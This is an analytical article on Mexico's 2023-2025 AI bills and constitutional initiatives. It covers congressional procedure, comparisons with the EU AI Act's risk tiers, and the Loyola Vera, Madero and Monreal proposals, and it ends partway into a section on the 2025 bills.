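# Mexico's AI bills and constitutional initiatives in Congress, 2023 to 2025

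## How Mexico's Congress makes law, and what the European risk tiers are

Mexico has no general law on artificial intelligence. Between 2023 and 2025, members of its federal Congress introduced a series of bills to create one, but Congress enacted none of them in those years. The best known are a 2023 bill on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics and a 2024 bill by Ricardo Monreal, then a senator for the governing party Morena, which sorted AI systems by risk on the European model. Other proposals would have added AI to Article 73 of the constitution, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. In Mexico, the term initiative (*iniciativa*) covers both bills and proposed constitutional amendments as formally introduced. Parliamentary procedure largely determined what happened to these initiatives, and much of the content of the later ones came from the European Union's 2024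 regulation on AI, the EU AI Act.

### The route of a bill

Mexican voters elect 500 deputies every three years and 128 senators every six. Each three-year Congress is called a legislature and has a number. The LXV Legislature sat from September 2021 to August 2024, and the LXVI began in September 2024. Ordinary sessions normally run from 1 September to 15 December and from 1 February to 30 April.

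Article 71 of the constitution gives the right to introduce bills to the president, every deputy and senator, the legislatures of the states and Mexico City, and groups of citizens equal to at least 0.13 percent of the voter roll (Senado de la República, *Marco Jurídico*, the Senate's compendium of parliamentary law, 2024). A single deputy can therefore introduce a complete AI law without anyone else's support.

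On the opening day of each ordinary session, the president may select up to two of the executive's own initiatives for preferential treatment. The chamber that receives such a bill must debate and vote on it within 30 calendar days. If it does not, the bill becomes the first item at the next sitting. The second chamber then has the same time limit. Constitutional amendments and bills from legislators do not qualify.

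All other initiatives go to a committee, which must approve a report (*dictamen*) before the full chamber votes. Article 72 governs the steps after that. A bill that passes one chamber moves to the other, and if the second chamber approves it, it goes to the president, who has 30 days to return it with objections. Congress can override those objections with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first reconsiders only the changed parts. If the chamber where a bill was introduced rejects it, the bill cannot return during that year's sessions.

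Bills are much more likely to get no vote, because the committee never reports on them, than to be voted down. Committees have deadlines. In the Chamber of Deputies, a committee may ask for one extension of at most 45 days under Article 183 of the chamber's rules, as reproduced in the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2025). That document analyses a proposal by a Morena deputy, María del Rosario Orozco Caballero, to let committees extend their own deadlines and to delete the 45-day cap. If a committee has not reported after a month, Article 72 allows sponsors to start the same bill again in the other chamber, where it also needs a committee report.

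The final deadline for a deputy's bill is the end of the legislature. The Cámara de Diputados' *Decreto por el que se reforman y derogan diversas disposiciones del Reglamento* (2023) changed Article 184 of the chamber's rules in December 2023. Since then, the chamber has treated any initiative without a committee report by that deadline as rejected and archived it as "totally and definitively concluded". A bill that the Senate has already passed and sent over, called a *minuta*, carries over to the next legislature if its own deadline is still running. If a committee has finished its report but the chamber has not voted, the party leaders may bring the report to the floor in the new legislature's first session. An AI bill from the LXV Legislature therefore had to clear at least its committee by August 2024, or someone had to introduce it again.

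The Senate's practice has been looser. Article 219 of its rules provides for senators' initiatives to lapse when the committee's time runs out, but the LXIV and LXV Legislatures chose to keep various overdue initiatives pending. The backlog led the Senate's governing board to draw up the Senado de la República's *Acuerdo de la Mesa Directiva para dar conclusión a las iniciativas* (2024), dated 25 April 2024, for the full chamber to adopt. Its operative clause closes all senators' initiatives introduced before 30 April 2024 and still awaiting a committee report, although its stated reasons refer only to initiatives from before September 2023. The board presented the measure as housekeeping, since the files would go to the historical archive and anyone with the right of initiative could propose a new bill on the same subject.

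When the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee presented its final report in July 2024, members from Morena and the opposition agreed that the legislature had left cybersecurity and the ethical and legal handling of AI unfinished, according to Latinus' *Los diputados dejaron pendiente la legislación sobre ciberseguridad e inteligencia artificial* (2024).

### Which subjects belong to Congress

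Mexico is a federation, and its Congress has only the powers that the constitution grants it. Article 73 lists most of them. It also lets Congress pass the laws it needs to put its granted powers into effect, which extends its authority somewhat, but not to every subject. Article 124 reserves to the states and Mexico City all powers that the constitution does not expressly grant to the federal authorities.

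Article 73 does not mention artificial intelligence, but it does cover several related subjects, including information and communication technologies, telecommunications and the internet (clause XVII), commerce (clause X), copyright (clause XXV), and science, technology and innovation (clause XXIX-F). The initiatives to amend Article 73 stem from the question of whether these clauses already allow Congress to regulate AI. The question also arises early in the review of bills. The Cámara de Diputados's analysis of the Orozco Caballero proposal has a section on constitutionality, where the chamber's staff name the clause of Article 71 that entitles the sponsor to introduce the bill and the clause of Article 73 that entitles Congress to pass it.

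The choice of clause also affects the kind of law that Congress can write. A federal law binds within federal jurisdiction, and federal authorities apply it. A general law divides duties on a subject among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and the states then usually legislate within its terms. Clause XXIX-G, for example, empowers Congress to pass environmental laws under which all three levels of government act, each within its own powers. Clause XXIII Bis, added in 2021, authorises a general law on private security that sets the rules for security companies across the country, names the authority that licenses them and specifies how they coordinate with federal, state and municipal police. Under a federal law, one national regulator could supervise companies that sell AI systems, while a general law could also assign duties to state prosecutors, schools or hospitals.

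Adding a subject to Article 73 requires a constitutional amendment under Article 135. Two thirds of the members present in each chamber must approve the text. With every seat filled and every member present, that means 334 deputies and 86 senators; with the minimum quorum of 251 deputies and 65 senators, it means 168 and 44. A majority of the legislatures of the 31 states and Mexico City, at least 17, must then approve the amendment. Congress counts their votes and declares the amendment adopted.

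These thresholds are high, but constitutional amendments can still pass quickly. The Senado de la República lists six constitutional decrees published in the official gazette between 15 September and 31 October 2024. They dealt with the judiciary, the National Guard, Indigenous peoples, railways, state companies and a bar on court challenges to constitutional amendments. A governing majority that wanted AI in Article 73 could have added it within weeks, so the difficulty of amending the constitution is a weak explanation for why those initiatives failed.

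### The European risk tiers

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, so the same technique can carry no special duties in one product and heavy ones in another, depending on the harm it could do there. The Act is usually described as having four risk classes, although it does not number them.

The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring. A social scoring system rates people by their behaviour or personal traits, and the rating leads to bad treatment that is unrelated to the original behaviour or out of proportion to it. No company or authority may use such a system in the Union, whatever its safeguards.

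High-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, are legal but subject to most of the Act's obligations. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, is also high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it.

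Transparency duties apply to systems that might mislead people about what they are dealing with. For instance, the operator of a customer-service chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and has no comparable duties. Separate rules cover the large general-purpose models that many of these products run on.

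In most cases, no European authority approves a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For nearly all the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, declares that it conforms and registers it. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric systems and for products whose safety laws already require outside testing. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards and order a system off the market. Monreal's bill was modelled on the Act but would have required a Mexican authority's approval before distribution.

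The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

The original Act banned the first prohibited practices from February 2025 and set August 2026 as the start date for obligations on most high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for AI inside regulated products is 2 August 2028.

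The delay covered only part of the Act. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The amendment also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

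Because of this timing, Mexican legislators were borrowing a scheme whose central part, the rules for high-risk systems, nobody yet had to follow. Throughout 2024 and 2025 there was no European record of what high-risk compliance cost, how well self-assessment worked or how regulators would use their fines, and there is still none for high-risk systems.

### How many bills there were

The Mexico chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reports 58 bills between 2020 and July 2024 that dealt with AI either generally or specifically. This is the most specific count available. The chapter, written by lawyers at White & Case, credits the figure to the computer science department of the National University of Mexico but names no publication, so the criteria for counting bills are unclear. Another count put the total above 60 by early 2025.

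Both figures count how often legislators introduced a proposal, so they are a poor guide to how many proposals were pending at any moment. Under the Chamber of Deputies' rules, deputies' initiatives that had no committee report by the end of August 2024 lapsed. The Chambers chapter, last updated in May 2025, therefore cannot be right to describe all 58 bills as still under analysis in Congress. Such totals may also count the same proposal more than once, since a sponsor may reintroduce a lapsed text or take it to the other chamber after a month.

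Most of the bills proposed amendments to existing laws. Some would have added crimes to the Federal Criminal Code, for sexually explicit deepfakes or for cyberattacks that use AI. A July 2024 bill would have let authors and performers authorise or forbid AI-generated audiovisual material derived from their work. Three of the 58 proposed to amend the constitution. Few bills proposed a whole AI statute. The guide describes four, including one for a national law with its own AI centre, which dates from December 2024, after the count had closed.

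Bills of both kinds continued into 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster records a framework bill, introduced on 22 April 2025, with a risk classification, a National AI Council and a platform for auditing algorithms. A bill to amend the penal code and the copyright law to deal with generative AI followed eight days later. The narrower kind led to legislation on 14 May 2026, when Mexico changed its labour and copyright laws to require a performer's prior written agreement for certain AI clones of their voice or image. Mexico still has no general AI law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Mexico* refers companies to the existing laws on data protection, consumers, finance and intellectual property.

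## The 2023 bill on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics

Ignacio Loyola Vera, a deputy for the conservative opposition party PAN, introduced the first bill for a complete AI statute. His *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, dated 23 May 2023, has 19 articles in three chapters. It would have created a national ethics council and left the detailed rules to *Normas Oficiales Mexicanas*, the binding technical standards that federal agencies issue. The 2023 edition of the Chambers guide describes it as the only proposal for a new AI law in Mexico as of May 2023.

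### Where the bill came from

Loyola Vera complained that the federal government had stopped pursuing AI policy. In 2018, the last year of Enrique Peña Nieto's presidency, the government presented an AI strategy, set up a subcommittee on AI and deep learning, and wrote a guide to analysing the impact of AI systems in federal agencies. Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government kept the digital strategy office, but the office's March 2021 planning document concentrated on digital inclusion, free software, technological sovereignty and information security, and did not explicitly mention AI. Loyola Vera took this account from a March 2023 memorandum written for the Fundación Miguel Estrada Iturbide.

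The bill's ethical content came from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021. Morandín-Ahuerma (2023) explains in *Diez recomendaciones de la UNESCO sobre ética de la inteligencia artificial* that a special group of experts drafted it to guide policymakers. The Recommendation's principles include fairness, transparency, accountability, inclusion and privacy. It also rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

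Loyola Vera presented the Recommendation as an agreement, signed by 193 countries, that committed them to create regulation. This overstates its force, because a UNESCO recommendation gives states guidance but, unlike a treaty, does not bind them to pass a law. His claim that Mexico had done little to apply it was better supported.

The bill bases its account of the technology on a popular book by Lasse Rouhiainen and a long extract from the legal scholar Israel Cedillo Lazcano about bias in machine learning. It does not mention the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. Loyola Vera argued that Article 73 already gave Congress the power to legislate on AI, because AI is an information technology.

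### The council

The bill's central institution is the Mexican Council of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a decentralised public body that would make its own decisions. Article 3 gives it 14 members.

| Source of members | Seats |
|---|---|
| President of the Republic | 1 |
| National Conference on Science and Technology | 2 |
| Public research system | 2 |
| National Council of Science and Technology (CONACyT) | 1 |
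| National Human Rights Commission | 1 |
| Civil society | 2 |
| Private-sector organisations | 2 |
| National statistics institute (INEGI) | 1 |
| Congress, preferably one senator and one deputy from the science committees | 2 |

Ten of the seats belong to the state in one form or another. The article specifies who makes the choice only for the president's appointee, so the bill leaves open which organisations would represent civil society or business, and who would pick them. Neither the data protection authority nor the telecommunications regulator has a seat, although the bill deals with personal data and bases its constitutional case on information technology.

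Members would serve for four years and elect one of themselves president for a two-year term. The others would be "honorary councillors" with a voice and a vote. The bill sets no quorum and provides no casting vote, although the body has an even number of members and its votes could tie. It requires gender parity and the inclusion of Indigenous and Afro-Mexican people.

The bill defines the council's reporting duties more clearly than its powers. The council would publish an annual report on its oversight work through channels provided by the president's office, and would report to the full Chamber of Deputies at least once a year. A technical secretariat with expert staff would compile the council's decisions. The bill provides no budget for these activities.

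### The rules and their enforcement

Under Articles 15 and 19, everyone who develops, researches or uses AI in Mexico would have had to follow the official standards on AI ethics. The council would have "guide[d] and advise[d]" on these standards, but the bill does not specify which agency would write them, what they must contain or when they would be due. The law would have taken effect the day after publication, so companies would have had a duty to comply before the standards existed.

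Leaving the detail to standards has some merit, since an agency can revise a technical rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a statute that delegates this way normally sets goals for the agency, and this bill offers only general principles, such as respect for human rights and non-discrimination. It has no risk tiers, so it would not have required the agency to treat a medical diagnosis system more strictly than a spam filter.

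The definition of AI makes the problem worse. Article 2 calls it "the scientific discipline" concerned with programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. The wording comes from the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, which the bill quotes in its statement of reasons. This definition describes a field of study, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular product falls under the law. A company that screens loan applications with a simple scoring formula could not tell from it whether it was using AI.

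The bill defines robotics just as broadly, covering devices that use computing to do jobs in place of people. Article 15 would require any public or private body to give the council information about its use of AI or robotics, so a car plant with welding robots, a bank with a fraud filter and a shop with a chatbot would all have the same duty. The bill sets no minimum size, reporting interval or list of what to disclose. Loyola Vera cited an IBM-commissioned survey in which 31 percent of companies in Mexico said they had put AI to use. The council could therefore have received a very large number of filings, or none if companies waited for instructions.

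Part of the bill's purpose was to collect statistics on the use of AI and robotics through a new national network, with INEGI as the centre that produces the information. Loyola Vera said he wanted to lay foundations for later regulation, and collecting these figures could be a reasonable first step for a government that does not know who uses AI. But the operative article on the network is a single sentence requiring the council to oversee and promote its creation.

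The bill's only prohibition, Article 18, bars public and private bodies from misusing AI or robotics "for purposes of" social manipulation, discrimination or violation of the rule of law. The bill defines none of these terms, and the reference to purposes narrows the ban considerably. Cedillo Lazcano describes how Amazon found that its recruitment software tended to sideline certain applicants. Amazon had not built the software for that purpose, so Article 18 would probably not have covered it. Article 17 sets out only a principle that AI must be developed and used without discrimination, whatever the intention. None of the bill's 19 articles mentions social scoring or mass surveillance, although the UNESCO Recommendation explicitly rejects both and the bill's statement of reasons lists them.

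If an employer deliberately used AI to turn away Indigenous applicants, the council could ask for information under Article 15, but it could not inspect the system, order a change or impose a fine. Article 7 would require the council to report the breach to a "Mexican Council of Science, Technology and Innovation" for "the corresponding sanctions". The bill mentions that body nowhere else, and its list of definitions refers to CONACyT instead. Whichever body received the report would have to find a penalty in another law, because the bill contains none. Mexican labour law already forbids discrimination in hiring, so the bill would have added little to the existing remedy beyond a referral.

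The bill also does not require anyone to assess a system before using it. The 2018 guide to impact analysis, which Loyola Vera cites as evidence of Mexico's earlier progress, would have remained non-binding.

### The academic assessment

In *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética*, Mendoza Becerril and Silva López (2024), law professors at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana, compare the bill with international texts on AI ethics. They credit it with recognising early that AI needed regulation, putting human rights and dignity first, and following the UNESCO Recommendation's human-centred approach. They mainly criticise it for stating ethical principles without saying how to apply them in particular sectors. They also find that it leaves the council's funding and powers unclear, lacks supervision mechanisms, and does not deal with autonomous AI or malicious use.

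These criticisms fit the text of 23 May, but the professors seem to have worked from a different one. They date the bill to 30 March 2023 and say that Article 8 bans social scoring and mass surveillance, Article 9 makes developers and users responsible for what their systems do, and Articles 16 and 17 provide for fines, suspensions and closures. In the May text, Article 8 concerns the council's annual report, Article 9 the legal duties of its members, and Articles 16 and 17 existing rights and general principles. Chambers also cites the bill under a title without the word "robotics". An earlier version is the most likely explanation. If the professors describe it accurately, Loyola Vera weakened the bill before May by removing the penalties and the clearest prohibitions.

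One of their objections, that the bill has no clear mechanism for civil society to take part, does not hold for the May text. Article 3 reserves two seats for civil society, though the text does not include a method for filling them.

### In committee

The other PAN deputies signed the bill. It went to the Science, Technology and Innovation Committee, and the Budget Committee was to give an opinion, according to a May bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados (2023).

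The committee's chair was Javier Joaquín López Casarín of the PVEM, a party allied with Morena. According to the Cámara de Diputados, he held a forum on AI regulation in October 2023 and said that the committee was working on its report on Loyola Vera's bill. The bill is not known to have gone further.

The speakers at the forum made different recommendations. David Morales González, of the National University's Acatlán campus, called for urgent legislation on the use of AI but not on its development, which the bill also covered. Hugo Rodríguez Reséndiz, an engineering professor in Querétaro, preferred an adaptable framework to a punitive law. The lawyer Kiyoshi Tsuru urged deputies to act at once, but also to compare foreign proposals exhaustively.

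Senator Alejandra Lagunes, of the chair's own party, thought universal internet access, digital inclusion, education and the rule of law had to come before regulation. Her position matched work already under way in the Senate. According to Covington's *New Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Mexico* (2025), the Senate and civil society groups had founded the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in April 2023, and it developed standards and good practices for a future national strategy with support from UNESCO and the OECD.

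In December the committee's secretary, Judith Celina Tanori Córdova of Morena, told a seminar that regulation should balance the benefits of science against people's rights, the Cámara de Diputados reported. In March 2024 López Casarín introduced a cybersecurity bill that did not directly regulate AI systems. There is no record that the committee approved a report on Loyola Vera's bill, which lapsed with the LXV Legislature at the end of August.

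### Gustavo Madero's bill on the use of AI

Senator Gustavo Madero Muñoz, of the small cross-party Grupo Plural, took a more direct approach in his *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, which he signed on 27 November 2023 and introduced the next day. Its 22 articles list prohibited uses, impose duties and provide for fines. The bill creates no council and does not depend on future standards.

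Madero had read press reports about the draft EU AI Act, and his bill shows its influence. He defined AI as computer systems that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings, which is close to the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Three of his five prohibitions also resemble that proposal. They cover subliminal techniques that cause harm, systems that exploit people's age or disability to change their behaviour, and real-time biometric identification in public places. He did not adopt the European rules for high-risk systems, so all uses that were not prohibited had the same general duties.

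The exceptions to the biometric ban are broad. The authorities could scan faces in a public square to find victims, to locate a person who had committed any crime, however minor, or to protect national security. The bill does not require a court's permission. The other two prohibitions go further than the European ones. One bars services that produce "any differential treatment" based on membership in any group. Read literally, this would forbid a health app from recommending breast cancer screening only to women. The other bans using AI to alter images, sound or data to pass them off as true, whereas the EU AI Act generally requires disclosure.

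Sellers and developers would also have had to tell users when AI had contributed to a result. To protect copyright, Article 6 also requires "artificial intelligence systems" to disclose the sources of information behind each final product, but it does not say which person must fulfil this duty. Disclosure may be workable for a search tool that retrieves identifiable documents, but it is much harder for a language model, whose answers draw on patterns from a vast body of training text and usually have no short list of sources.

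Under the bill, the National Copyright Institute would have handled enforcement. The institute is suited to disputes over authors' rights, but it would also have had to judge cases involving facial recognition, psychological harm and discrimination. It could act only on a complaint from an interested party. The accused company would have five working days to reply and possibly five more to produce evidence, after which the institute would have at most five to decide. The procedure requires notice to developers and sellers but not to users, so it is unclear how a complaint could proceed against a police force that had bought a facial recognition system and used it illegally.

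Penalties ranged from a warning to a fine of 100 to 2,000 UMA, the official unit Mexico uses to set fines. At the 2023 value of 103.74 pesos per unit, the maximum fine was about 207,000 pesos (roughly 12,000 US dollars). The institute had to consider the offender's means and any repeat offences, but it could not exceed that limit or order a system off the market. A large technology company could have treated the fine as a minor expense, though Article 22 left the company open to separate civil or criminal liability.

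There is no record of a committee report on Madero's bill either. The bill fell under the operative clause of the Senate's April 2024 measure to close overdue initiatives.

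## Ricardo Monreal's 2024 bill and its successors: risk tiers and prior authorisation

Unlike Loyola Vera's and Madero's bills, Ricardo Monreal's Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence would have let a public authority keep a dangerous AI product off the market. It would have given the power to authorise AI systems to the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), the autonomous agency that regulated telephone companies and broadcasters, and it would have set fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual income.

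Monreal most likely introduced the bill in late February 2024, though sources give different dates. *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico* (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), a circular from the law firm Basham, gives 27 February. *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, gives 28 February. *Mexico* (García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), a guide by the law firm Galicia, gives 2 April. The Basham circular is dated 5 March, so the bill was public well before April, and 2 April may be the date of a later step in the Senate.

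Monreal took his risk tiers from a draft of the EU AI Act, which was not yet law. European negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023, but the European Parliament approved the text only on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, according to Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*. Athié Cervantes and colleagues name a Chilean bill as Monreal's other main model.

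### How far the bill followed Europe

| | Monreal's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Unacceptable, high, and low or minimal | Four classes, plus rules for general-purpose models |
| Banned | Systems capable of severe physical or psychological harm; biometric identification without consent | A list of specific practices |
| Permission before launch | Required from the IFT, for high-risk systems or for all (accounts differ) | Not required in most cases; providers assess their own systems |
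| Foreign providers | Covered if they offer services in Mexico or if people there use the output | Covered on similar terms |
| Authority | IFT, with a National AI Commission of scientists as adviser | Authorities in each member state, and the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of annual income | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices; 15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches |

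Monreal's bill defines AI differently from the European regulation, although García Giorgana and colleagues consider the two definitions very similar and call the bill a shorter version of the regulation. The definition they quote from the bill covers computer programs that can perform "calculations, operations, research or reasoning" comparable to those of the human mind, which is close to the dictionary wording in Loyola Vera's bill. The European definition depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A payroll spreadsheet does not do this, so it falls outside the European rules, but it does perform calculations that a person could do mentally. An accounting software company therefore could not be sure that its products fell outside Monreal's definition.

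The top tier also differs from Europe's, which bans particular practices. Monreal's bill, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, bans systems according to the harm they can cause. A surgical robot or a car's automatic braking system can cause severe physical harm if it fails, so Monreal's test, read literally, would have prohibited both. European law generally treats such products as high-risk but legal. The IFT would presumably have read the test more narrowly, but manufacturers would have had to wait for the agency to confirm this.

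His other ground for a ban, biometric identification without consent, is stricter than the European rule. His ban would stop a supermarket from matching shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves. It would also seem to stop the police from using facial recognition to find a kidnapper in camera footage, unless the bill made an exception for the police. The European ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement in public places and has exceptions, such as searches for missing people. Madero, by contrast, had proposed broad exceptions for the police.

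The bill may have been weaker on social scoring than its model. Neither of the two criteria would clearly cover a landlords' association that rated tenants by their social media posts, because the ratings would need no biometric data and a refused lease is not obviously a severe physical or psychological harm.

Monreal's bill merged the EU AI Act's two lowest risk classes into one. The EU Act places no special duties on a spam filter, but Monreal's bill would have required monitoring and transparency even for low-risk systems, according to FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a guide from a company that sells AI compliance software. For high-risk systems, the *Overview* lists a thorough assessment and human oversight, both of which the EU also requires.

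The bill went further than European law on copyright. Article 18 would have required anyone registering a work to say whether AI had generated all or part of it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation*. FairNow reports that developers would also have needed rights holders' consent before training a system on their material. European law generally lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for training unless the rights holder has objected, and the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those objections. Providers had trained the large chatbots of 2024 on vast quantities of web text without asking the writers, so they could hardly have complied with Monreal's bill without training new models.

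### Permission before launch

The most important detail is which AI systems would need prior authorisation, and the two fullest summaries conflict on it. Athié Cervantes and colleagues say that providers would need the IFT's prior authorisation to offer AI systems in Mexico, even free of charge, and they mention no exemption for the lower tier. FairNow says the requirement would apply only to high-risk systems.

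The Basham lawyers practise in Mexico and wrote within about a week of the bill's introduction, so their account deserves more weight. But FairNow's version fits a system of risk tiers better, because separating high from low risk matters less if both need a permit. Even on the narrower reading, Monreal's bill departed from Europe's reliance on self-assessment.

The case for prior approval is reasonable. A company that assesses its own system has a commercial interest in the result, and the people the system harms may never learn that software was involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom knows how the employer drew up the shortlist. A regulator that sees test results before launch can demand changes when they cost less to make.

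If Basham's reading is right, the IFT would have had to decide on every chatbot, translation app and photo filter offered in Mexico, under a definition that may have included ordinary software. Developers also update AI products constantly, so a system may differ from the version approved a few months earlier. Requiring permits for all of them would probably have caused long delays or reduced approval to a formality. A requirement limited to high-risk systems would have been more manageable.

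Enforcement abroad would have been harder still. García Giorgana and colleagues expect most AI developers to be outside Mexico, and point out that even serving legal papers on them requires international cooperation. The IFT could have fined a multinational with a Mexican subsidiary, but a volunteer group that published a free model from another country might have no income, so a fine of 10 percent of its income would be zero. FairNow says the authorities could also have issued warnings and suspended systems, but suspending a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers is close to impossible.

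### A hiring tool under the bill

Suppose a Mexican company with an annual income of 500 million pesos sells software that ranks job applicants. This software is high-risk under European law, on which Monreal modelled his bill, so his high tier probably covered it too. If so, the company would have needed the IFT's authorisation before its first sale, whichever account of the permit rule is correct. It would also have had to assess the software, arrange for a person to oversee it and tell applicants that they were dealing with AI. The maximum fine for breaking the law would have been 50 million pesos.

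At early 2024 exchange rates, the company's income is about 27 million euros. Its maximum fine for breaching the EU AI Act's high-risk rules would depend on its size. With fewer than 250 employees, it would normally count as a small or medium-sized firm and face the lower of the two limits, 3 percent of turnover, which is 15 million pesos. With a larger workforce, it would face the higher limit of 15 million euros, about 280 million pesos.

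Monreal's higher percentage would therefore have meant a larger maximum fine than Europe's for small firms and very large ones, but a smaller one for some companies in between. For multinationals, the comparison also depends on whose income counts. Europe uses worldwide turnover, while Basham's summary refers to the annual income of "the infringing entities", which might have meant only a local subsidiary.

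### Reactions and alternatives

The Basham lawyers cautioned that a system of authorisations and fines "could have an important effect" on the development and sale of AI in Mexico. The bill never reached a debate where Monreal would have had to respond to this concern.

On 15 May 2024 Alejandra Lagunes, the PVEM senator who had wanted digital inclusion before regulation, presented a National AI Agenda for 2024 to 2030, prepared by the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence. According to García Giorgana and colleagues, the agenda recommends regulation according to risk, as Monreal's bill does, but it wants rules to arrive gradually and accepts self-regulation as a suitable method. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before the full rules apply. Instead of relying on one licensing authority, it would strengthen the existing regulators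 for data protection, consumers, competition and telecommunications, with an AI office in a new National Digital Agency to coordinate them.

The agenda's division of labour suits AI better in one respect, because a hiring tool raises questions of discrimination and personal data, which a telecommunications regulator has no particular knowledge of. García Giorgana and colleagues nevertheless report that many saw the IFT as the natural regulator because of its technical expertise. The IFT also had trained staff and a budget, whereas Loyola Vera's ethics council would have had to find both.

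Jaime Bueno Zertuche, a PRI deputy, had proposed an autonomous agency to develop and run national AI policy during the same legislature. The consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos, in *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), listed his proposal and Monreal's among the notable ones that failed to become law. It recommended risk tiers, clear bans on dangerous systems and a national supervisory body, an approach close to Monreal's. It also noted the common criticism that the European Act's compliance costs could hold back start-ups.

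### The 2024 elections and the end of the IFT

Monreal introduced the bill about two months before the last ordinary session of the LXV Legislature ended on 30 April. Mexico held presidential and congressional elections on 2 June, and García Giorgana and colleagues attribute the lack of debate on the bill to the campaign. The Senate's April measure to close overdue initiatives applied to this bill whichever of the three dates is correct.

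The elections adequately explain the lack of activity on the bill in March and April 2024, but not why it wasn't reintroduced afterwards. Morena and its allies won large majorities, and Monreal moved to the Chamber of Deputies in September as leader of Morena's deputies, which put him in a good position to reintroduce it. García Giorgana and colleagues, writing before the new Congress met, expected AI to be among its priorities because President-elect Claudia Sheinbaum had promised to put science and technology high on her agenda. In 2025 Monreal instead proposed a constitutional amendment on AI.

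By then his bill had lost its proposed regulator, the IFT. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had proposed abolishing the IFT and several other autonomous bodies on 5 February 2024, about three weeks before Monreal proposed putting the IFT in charge of AI. Monreal may have doubted that the plan would pass, since the governing coalition did not have the votes to amend the constitution until after the elections. The amendment to Article 28, published on 20 December 2024, eliminated the IFT as an autonomous body, as Access Now's *Principios de libertad de expresión y derechos humanos* (2025) recounts.

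The institute kept working until Congress had passed a law to replace it. On 8 May 2025 its president, Javier Juárez Mojica, told a Senate hearing (Senado de la República, *Conversatorio de análisis*, 2025) that the IFT had stated its position on the reform in February 2024, but that those who amended the constitution had since decided how to proceed. He also said that the institute's rules for the dominant telecommunications company had helped cut that company's share of fixed broadband from 73 to 39 percent, and of mobile broadband from 82 to 62 percent. He credited the specialised staff and asked senators to spell out how the new law would protect their rights. Those staff were the main reason to give the IFT oversight of AI, although the achievements he listed were in market competition and none involved judging an algorithm.

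The new telecommunications law took effect in July 2025. It created a Telecommunications Regulatory Commission inside the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, which belongs to the federal executive. The commission took over from the IFT in October.

Replacing the IFT's name with its successor's in Monreal's text would not have restored his design. Universidad La Salle's *Comentarios a la Iniciativa de Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* says that the 2013 constitutional reform that made the IFT autonomous also gave it express power to issue general rules, and that the 2024 reform removed that power. The university called it a serious error to transfer the IFT's powers to an executive agency without this constitutional basis. Independence matters most when the state itself uses AI. Monreal's bill would have had an autonomous body decide whether a federal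 police force could use a facial recognition system, but after the reform that decision would fall to a commission within the same executive branch as the police.

Chambers suggests that the reorganisation of the federal government, which created a science ministry as well as the digital agency, may have stalled AI bills. This is plausible for late 2024 and 2025, when no sponsor could be sure which institution would hold which powers, but it cannot explain why the 2023 bills stalled.

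### The bills of 2025

Gabriela Jiménez Godoy and other Morena deputies made the first of three new proposals for a complete statute. The Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) printed their Federal Law for the Ethical, Sovereign and Inclusive Development of Artificial Intelligence on 30 April, the last day of the spring session. It is evidently the framework bill that Morrison Foerster dates to 22 April. In her statement of reasons (Cámara de Diputados, *Ley Federal para el Desarrollo Ético, Soberano e Inclusivo*), Jiménez argues that automated decisions have begun to affect people's rights and reputations directly.

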